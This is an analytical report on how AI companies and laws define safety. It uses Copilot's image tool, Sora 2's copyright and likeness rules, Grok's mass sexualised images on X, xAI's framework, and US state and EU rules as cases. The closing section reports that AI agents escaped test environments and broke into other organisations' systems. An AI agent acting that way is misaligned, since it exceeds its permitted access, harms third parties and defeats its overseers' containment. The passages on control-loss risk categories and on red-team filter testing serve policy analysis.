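| When | What Jones did | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Reported the problem inside Microsoft | Microsoft advised him to take it to OpenAI |
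| December 2023 | Took it to OpenAI, and posted an open letter to the company on LinkedIn | Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete the post, and he did |
| By early March 2024 | Wrote to a US senator, met Senate staff, and went to the attorney general of Washington State | No known public action |
| 6 March 2024 | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further |

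Microsoft refused to withdraw the tool. Jones then pressed for disclosures on the product, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. His three months of complaints inside the company had achieved less than the press coverage that followed his letter to the FTC. Two days after the letter, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the requests he had complained about, though the tool still produced copyrighted characters.

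Microsoft's advice to go to OpenAI was partly reasonable. Jones himself thought the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3, which only OpenAI could retrain. But he also told O'Brien that people using the same model through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful images, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem itself by adding similar safeguards.

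Microsoft told the press that it was committed to addressing "employee concerns about company policies" and that it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones. It also thanked him for his testing. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had rules covering psychological injury, so a product that showed sexualised images to people who had not asked for them, possibly children, would seem to be a case for that office. Neither Jones's letters, as quoted in the press, nor Microsoft's reply shows whether the office ever examined the tool. None of the many people Jones could write to had a duty to decide within a set time whether the tool should stay on the market.

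Jones's complaint was also very broad. His letter to the FTC listed political bias, drug use, conspiracy theories, religion, and misuse of trademarks and copyrights along with the violence and the sexualised images. Quartz also reported his claim that some of the pictures might break copyright law. A manager who thought that a cartoon character was no reason to withdraw a product could dismiss the copyright complaint and the demand for withdrawal along with it. People who favour a narrow scope for safety worry about this. Jones might have done better to ask for withdrawal because of the sexualised images alone, and to refer the copyright problem to the lawyers.

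### Sora 2's two defaults

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the results. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) described four areas of risk, which did not include copyright. The four were harmful content such as violence and sexual material, misuse of likeness and deceptive videos, child safety, and the safety of teenage users.

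OpenAI had considered copyright before the launch, despite the omission. The day before, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was telling studios and talent agencies that copyrighted characters could appear in Sora videos unless the owners opted out. By contrast, OpenAI required real people to give explicit consent, through a feature called cameo, before any user could put them in a video.

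| Subject of the video | Where OpenAI dealt with it | Rule at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A living person | System card | Blocked unless the person opts in |
| A child in a sexual context | System card | Blocked |
| A dead celebrity | No separate rule in the system card | Allowed in practice |
| A studio's character | Copyright policy | Allowed unless the owner opts out |

An opt-in rule requires OpenAI to find the copyright owner and ask permission, while an opt-out rule leaves the owner to learn about the product, work out which characters are at risk and file a request. A large studio has staff for this, but an illustrator with one successful character probably does not.

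The opt-out rule lasted three days. On 3 October Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for people. He also wrote that the company hoped to share revenue with those who took part. The following week the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the rights holders'.

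Videos imitating Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, appeared without his consent soon after the launch. He went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October the union, the main talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which the company expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. OpenAI's safety rules already prohibited those videos, so Cranston only had to show that a safeguard had failed, whereas the studios had to get OpenAI to change its policy.

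The families of dead celebrities had neither a safeguard nor a copyright policy to rely on. The system card ruled out generating videos of public figures from written requests, but OpenAI allowed videos of what it called historical figures, even though dead people cannot record a cameo. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In mid-October OpenAI stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos, and it said that representatives of other dead public figures could also opt out. Two weeks earlier, it had abandoned an opt-out rule for cartoon characters.

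Copyright owners got OpenAI to change its policy in three days, without anyone at the company having to call copyright a safety issue. Jones, who called everything on his list a safety issue, waited three months for a partial fix. Studios can sue for large sums, and OpenAI wanted their business. The dispute had looked like a reason to stop the product, but it became a negotiation over price, and in December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

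Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*. Its closure is weak evidence about any of these disputes, since video is expensive to generate and companies close products for many reasons.

### What OpenAI measured before the Sora launch

OpenAI published test results for the harms that the system card did cover. Its red-teamers wrote thousands of requests meant to produce forbidden videos. OpenAI ran these requests through a version of the model that did not refuse, then measured how many of the unsafe results its filters caught and how many harmless videos they let through.

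OpenAI's filters caught 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness and 96.04% of other adult sexual content. They were strictest on self-harm, where they caught 99.7% of unsafe videos but also blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, the highest false alarm rate of any category. OpenAI published no minimum scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was satisfied with 96% or accepted it despite wanting a higher score.

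The tests show that a company can measure these harms before launch about as well as it can measure anything. A filter that catches 98.4% of attempts like the red-teamers' to produce sexual videos of real people would still let through 16,000 in a million. At launch, OpenAI also barred users from uploading photographs of realistic people and let people in only by invitation. Both restrictions reduce the number of attempts, which matters as much as the share the filter catches.

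OpenAI had promised stricter limits for minors on Sora 2, but a small outside group, the campaign organisation Ekō, found gaps in them. Ekō set up teen accounts and reported that it could easily generate videos of drug abuse, self-harm and school shootings. Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* also found that the app recommended degrading and antisemitic videos to those accounts. Ekō was looking for failures and wanted regulators to act, so its results don't show how often an ordinary teenager would see such content.

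### Grok on X, December 2025 and January 2026

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025 users began asking that account to alter photographs of real women and children so as to sexualise them, and it posted the results in public. Demand exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared pictures that Grok had made. In the following nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times.

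Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | One AI model found images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit | Random sample of 20,000, from 11 days beginning 29 December | AI-assisted analysis, scaled up to 4.6 million images | 65%, or 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |
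| AI Forensics, a nonprofit | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Automated analysis, with Google's Gemini estimating ages | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The totals differ partly because the New York Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while the Center also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the Center did not check whether people had consented, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower, though probably still very large.

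The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age or sexual content could move it further. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample does not support so firm a claim, because the Center's definition of a sexualised image is wider than most legal definitions of abuse material. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the AI Forensics study, found that 2% of the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger, but that percentage appears to include images that were not sexual. Even a much lower estimate would mean that the company's own account had published thousands of sexualised images of children.

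On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising urgent repairs. A chatbot writes that account's posts, so it is hard to know whether anyone at xAI had decided anything. X imposed the first clear restriction on 8 January, when it limited image generation to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, and paying users are easier to identify, but for several days people could buy access to the feature.

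On 14 January X went further and said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such edits where they were illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored such requests, though it still complied with some milder ones. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such images in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

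xAI thus took two weeks to impose on X a restriction that it could have launched with. It had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. As with GPT-4o, the figures a product manager would watch were excellent while the harm was growing.

### xAI's risk framework on the eve of the scandal

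On 30 December, the day before demand surged, xAI (2025) published an updated Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to comply with a new California law. It covered malicious use and loss of control, the same two categories of risk as the version xAI (2025) issued in August. The updated framework addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism and large-scale violence under malicious use, and did not mention sexual imagery.

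xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok could have met both conditions and still have undressed any person whose photograph a user supplied. The second condition is also very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

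One sentence in xAI's framework came close to addressing the problem. It set out a "basic refusal policy" of training models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime posing a risk of severe harm to others. Making sexual images of a child surely fits that description, but xAI tied tests or release conditions to the policy only for weapons, cyberattacks and mass violence. Employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously. One who had seen the image feature before launch could perhaps have cited the refusal policy, but could not have pointed to a failing test score.

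xAI also presented Grok's public account as an advantage for safety, because staff could watch how people used it and respond rapidly. The plan was sensible in principle, since abuse on a public feed is easier to see than abuse in private chats. In practice the abuse was visible from the start and the company took until 8 January to restrict it. Vergnolle, citing internal documents that The Washington Post reported on, writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Public monitoring does little good if almost nobody has the job of acting on it.

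Critics of xAI had focused on other weaknesses. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that an earlier version of the framework offered no strong evidence of safety against misaligned models and did not mention internal deployment. In December xAI added a sentence about reviewing catastrophic risks before wide internal use.

Since the scandal, xAI (2026) has issued another version, effective from 30 June. It adds harmful manipulation and now has four main risk domains, taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Sexual imagery, the cause of the scandal, is still not one of them, though xAI says it may assess other risks where relevant and that a serious incident can trigger new tests.

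The frontier frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also have no threshold for sexual imagery, so Grok's image feature would have passed them all. Those companies rely on separate rules and teams to deal with it. OpenAI, for instance, scans its models' inputs and outputs for child sexual abuse material and works with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For a later image model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors. Leaving sexual imagery out of the frontier framework does little harm if these separate safeguards are strong, but xAI's were not.

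### Regulators after the launch

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened inquiries in January. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), began a formal investigation on the 12th. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. The investigation covers X as a platform for sharing content. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, British law gives Ofcom no power to investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images.

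Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no findings. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content after the company fixed an unrelated fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

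The European Commission's inquiry comes closest to examining whether a proper launch review took place. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). This includes checking whether X submitted a risk assessment before the rollout, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

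Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read the three annual risk reports that X published under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X's service or closely tied to it. The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December, so X may yet show that it read the law correctly. But if a platform can choose which features to assess, it may never review the riskiest new one.

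The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and since 2 December the Act has prohibited systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. According to the conditions quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

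The second condition requires companies to have adequate safeguards before selling a general image generator in Europe, as Kitson (2026) points out in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. This rule can block a launch even if the company's own framework leaves the subject out. However, many of the 3 million Grok images counted by the Center may fall outside the ban, because the count included people in swimwear, while the ban on images of adults covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities.

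Governments and campaigners disagreed about whether the ban was wise. In comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a new prohibition, while Finland opposed adding any because it feared delaying the rest of the package. The digital rights group EDRi accepted that the harms were real, but objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the ban through when the AI Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions. Vergnolle would rather see Europe enforce its existing laws. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the ban's first days, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which gives her view some support. Small websites built for this purpose are hard to enforce against, but the ban may work better on large companies with European revenue to lose.

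### Who can give permission

Copyright, likeness and sexual imagery differ in who can consent to the use. A studio can license its character before a launch or accept payment afterwards, and either removes the harm to the studio. An adult can agree to appear in a video. Nobody can consent to sexual images on a child's behalf, and no payment makes such images acceptable.

Companies treat copyright as a cost because copyright owners can accept money. Suppose lawyers expect a launch to lead to $30 million in licence fees and settlements, and each week of delay would lose the company $10 million. Waiting four weeks to clear the rights would lose it $40 million, so launching and paying would be cheaper. The company may be behaving badly, but the calculation makes sense. A company can't reason this way about sexual images of children, because producing them is a crime that it can't resolve by paying.

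Copyright law works for owners who can afford lawyers, and many artists cannot. Artists also fear losing their market to machine-made imitations. A licence for one picture does not address that problem, and copyright may not forbid the imitations. These are serious complaints, but they concern how to divide the income from AI and what counts as copying, and safety specialists have no particular skill at answering such questions. The EU's code of practice puts copyright in its own chapter, apart from safety and security, although Helen Toner had listed copyright among OpenAI's safety and ethics problems in 2023.

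Likeness falls between copyright and sexual imagery. A famous actor can license their face much as a studio licenses a character, while an ordinary person whose face appears in a fraudulent or humiliating video mostly wants the video removed. OpenAI was right to put likeness in its system card and require consent first, because removing a video later does not delete the copies other people have saved.

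### Should either stop a launch?

A safety committee should probably not have a veto over copyright, since the general counsel can already object to a launch. The lawyers may still approve a product when the company can afford the expected damages, as perhaps happened with Sora's opt-out rule. But a legal opt-in rule would protect small artists better than a committee veto, and it would change the lawyers' advice without asking biosecurity experts to judge copyright questions.

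Sexual imagery has a much stronger claim to count as a safety issue. It meets most of OpenAI's five demanding criteria for tracking a catastrophic risk. Anyone can trace how an editing tool leads to the harm, and testers can measure how often filters fail. People made such images before, but the scale is new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok made over a million sexual images in little more than a week. Victims feel the harm at once, and nobody can recall every copy. Sexual imagery most clearly fails the severity criterion, because OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, though even that is arguable if grave injury can be psychological.

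A ban on what users may do gives staff no standard for deciding when a feature is too unsafe to release. X, for example, had a policy professing "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The usual objection to listing such harms in a framework is that criminal law and every company's terms already forbid them. But the frameworks require tests of whether a model would help with a chemical attack, which is also illegal.

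A more practical objection is that the people who review pathogens and cyberattacks are the wrong people for this work, and that a zero-tolerance rule would block every image generator because no filter catches everything. In many countries it is also illegal for testers to try to produce child abuse material, even to check a safeguard, so they have to test with lawful substitutes. This is perhaps why the Sora card has no score for that category. These are reasons to give the veto to specialists in child protection and image abuse rather than to a catastrophic-risk committee, and to let them judge the safeguards as a whole.

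Such a specialist would have needed little evidence to stop Grok's image editing. A few tests with photographs of consenting adult colleagues would have shown that the tool undressed people on request. The specialist could have let everything else launch on time and held back one popular feature, edits of real people, for a few weeks until the filters worked.

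## How laws in Europe and the United States fix the scope of safety

xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with a California law, and the law explains much of what the framework left out. Under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that September, the largest AI developers must publish rules for managing "catastrophic risk" and then follow them. Sexual images of real people fall outside the definition of that term, however many a model makes. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition. The European Union has a longer list of risks and a looser test for adding to it.

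### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The official text, California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets a minimum size for a catastrophe. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model has to:

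- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

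The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier draft that the California State Assembly analysed set it at 100. The words "single incident", which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses, probably exclude more than the figure does. Deaths that happen one at a time, as with the hospital algorithm that Silva described, do not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

A narrow definition has the advantage that a developer can work out fairly easily what it has to assess. Other laws cover some of what SB 53 omits. As Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out, most state AI laws, unlike the frontier laws, deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers.

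### What the three states require before a launch

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what protections it applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds itself. By launch day it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved, which it can do in a system card. Since the company can publish this summary at the same time as the model, it doesn't have to give outsiders a chance to object before launch.

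A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but one that is cheap to break. A company that loses $10 million for each week of delay would save more than the maximum fine for one violation by launching a day early. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to stop at a particular test score is easier to break than a promise to weigh the evidence carefully.

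The law may do more for employees who object to a launch. A large developer must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a danger anonymously, and must tell them every month what it has done in response. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. But this channel covers only catastrophic risks and violations of the Act. The OpenAI testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o could not have used it for that complaint, though California's general whistleblower law might protect them if they reported something illegal.

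New York came closest to giving a state the power to stop a launch. In the version both houses passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop) and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

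Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text removes both the ban and the injunctions and lowers the penalties to $1 million and $3 million (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

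The amendment made New York's law broader in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the original counted harm done by another person only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" and the harm was a "probable consequence". The amended definition requires only a material contribution.

Losing the ban matters more, because it would have made a company's lawyers consider before each launch whether a court might disagree with the safety team. Without it, they can just check that the paperwork is complete. The ban did have obvious weaknesses, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk and a judge would have had to assess a model's abilities in a hurry.

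| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Due by launch | Published framework and risk summary | The same, plus a filing on owners and contacts | The same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
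| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State can stop a launch because of the risk | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois bar large developers from releasing a model until they file a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This is a registration requirement and involves no judgment about the model.

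Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement in late amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the rules. A thorough auditor would ask whether the head of safety can actually delay a launch, and the company would have to publish the answer, with redactions.

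Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation. In both, the state makes companies disclose the facts and leaves buyers to judge which models are good or which shares are worth buying. The comparison works less well for catastrophic risk, because a person who buys a bad share loses their own money, while the victims of an epidemic that a model helped cause may never have used it.

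### Europe's three chapters

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must significantly affect the European market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise.

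Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The transparency chapter covers the documents that a developer keeps for regulators and for companies that build on its model. The copyright chapter covers how a developer collects training data and prevents infringing output. Both apply to all signatories with general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

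Under the safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks for each such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and xAI now list the same four in the frameworks they wrote partly for European regulators.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It starts by listing what could go wrong in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The signatory then checks each risk against the Act's definition. If the risk is specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale, the signatory must analyse it and decide whether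 it is acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory does not have to assess the risk further.

Nearly every harm in the disputes over GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok therefore appears somewhere in the safety chapter. But the company is the first to decide whether a harm counts, and it has an interest in counting few of them.

The code restricts the launch itself more than the American statutes do. Signatories promise to release a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set beforehand, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine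 providers 3%*, August 2026). No American state can take a model off the market under its frontier law.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. The others were cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The second draft, a month later, narrowed the entry to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that companies could consider.

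Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They argued that the drafters were making protections for fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, even though legislators had named both in the law. The Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, which had taken part in the consultation, made a similar complaint.

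The drafters relied mainly on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas software much simpler than a frontier model can discriminate. Other European laws also address discrimination in hiring, lending and public services, where a regulator can examine the system that made the decision.

Both sides had support in the text. Legislators named fundamental rights in the definition, which suggests that some risks to those rights can qualify. But they also limited the definition to risks that the most capable models add, much as OpenAI's "net new" criterion does. The final code is a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, but signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, which the third draft had left largely up to them.

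Cyber offence and weapons stayed on the mandatory list in every draft. Discrimination's status changed between drafts, although nobody had produced new evidence of how much harm it does. The disagreement was about which institution should handle it.

### xAI signs one chapter and Meta signs none

Most large Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions went too far.

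xAI could accept the safety chapter without the copyright chapter because the two were separate. If copyright had been part of the safety chapter, xAI would have had to accept or refuse both, and it might well have refused. People who want a narrow scope can fairly cite this as evidence that unrelated demands put companies off safety commitments. But xAI's signature did not protect the women and children whose pictures Grok altered six months later. The safety chapter lists intimate images among its examples of further risks, so xAI had promised at least to consider them.

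Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, so Meta has to show in some other way that it assesses systemic risks and respects copyright. xAI likewise has to show in some other way that it meets the obligations covered by the two chapters it rejected.

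### Three models under two laws

Three hypothetical models show how the definitions differ. Hackers use the first in a cyberattack that costs $1.2 billion. The second screens job applicants and rejects people because of their race. The third reproduces long passages from novels on request.

| Model | California's SB 53 | EU safety chapter | EU copyright chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.2 billion cyberattack | Covered only in some versions of the story | Mandatory assessment | Not relevant |
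| Racial screening | Not a catastrophic risk | Assessment only if the company finds the risk systemic | Not relevant |
| Copied novels | Not a catastrophic risk | Very unlikely to count as systemic | Safeguards and a way to complain |

The cyberattack costs more than $1 billion, but whether SB 53 covers it also depends on the model's role and the kind of loss. The first of the law's three routes to catastrophe, expert help for a human attacker, covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs the attack and the model writes the code, the harm seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also escaped somebody's control. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold, so if it accounts for $300 million of the $1.2 billion loss,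 the remaining $900 million is too little to qualify.

If the model acted alone and destroyed more than $1 billion in property, the company should have assessed that risk before launch if it was foreseeable. It would also have to report the incident to the state within 15 days. The EU code requires the company to assess cyber offence whether or not a human is in charge, and regardless of the size of the loss.

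For the hiring model, SB 53 requires only the general disclosures required for any new frontier model, such as its intended uses. Rejecting an applicant causes no death or loss of property in the law's sense, and a million rejections are not a single incident. A signatory of the EU code would have to consider the risk, but it could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities because older screening software also discriminates. The company would probably win that argument today, although a regulator could reply that no earlier program screened applicants for thousands of employers at once, and that a single flaw would now affect them all.

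Other laws suit this case better. American civil rights law forbids employers from hiring based on race, whatever software they use. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and sets separate requirements for it. Once those requirements take effect, they will apply to the finished hiring product.

Copying the novels is not a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. The law's list of crimes includes theft, but the US Supreme Court declined to treat copyright infringement as ordinary theft in *Dowling v. United States* in 1985. A different California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, as the California Legislature noted in its summary of SB 53. In Europe, a signatory of the copyright chapter has to take proportionate technical steps to stop its model from reproducing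 protected works unlawfully, forbid such uses in its terms, and give authors a way to complain.

SB 53 therefore protects less against hackers than its billion-dollar threshold suggests. The EU code's pre-launch protections are clearer for novelists than for job applicants.

### Consumer protection and companion chatbots

Consumer law has no minimum number of victims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead consumers about something important. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

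In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic warned the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

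The FTC has not announced any finding against either company. It cannot approve models in advance, but it can force companies to make lasting changes. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC could act over bias without deciding whether bias was a safety issue. However, the ban came after years of use, when staff had already followed or searched people.

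A deception case depends on what a company has promised. If a developer says it tests every model for harm to teenagers and then skips the test, the FTC has grounds for a case. Without such a statement, the agency must prove unfairness, which is usually harder. Like California's penalty for breaking a framework, this puts more risk on companies that make specific promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had separate leverage over OpenAI because its restructuring needed their consent.

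California has a separate law, SB 243, for chatbots that people treat as companions. Since January 2026, it has barred operators from letting such a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and an injunction. Whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT may depend on how people use it. On paper, a California court can order a company to stop running a companion chatbot that lacks such a protocol, but SB 53 does not let a court do the same for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Legislators seem to have found it easier to set a firm condition for a familiar harm with a known remedy than for a harm that nobody has yet seen.

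### Does research before release count?

Some serious incidents in 2026 happened before any launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

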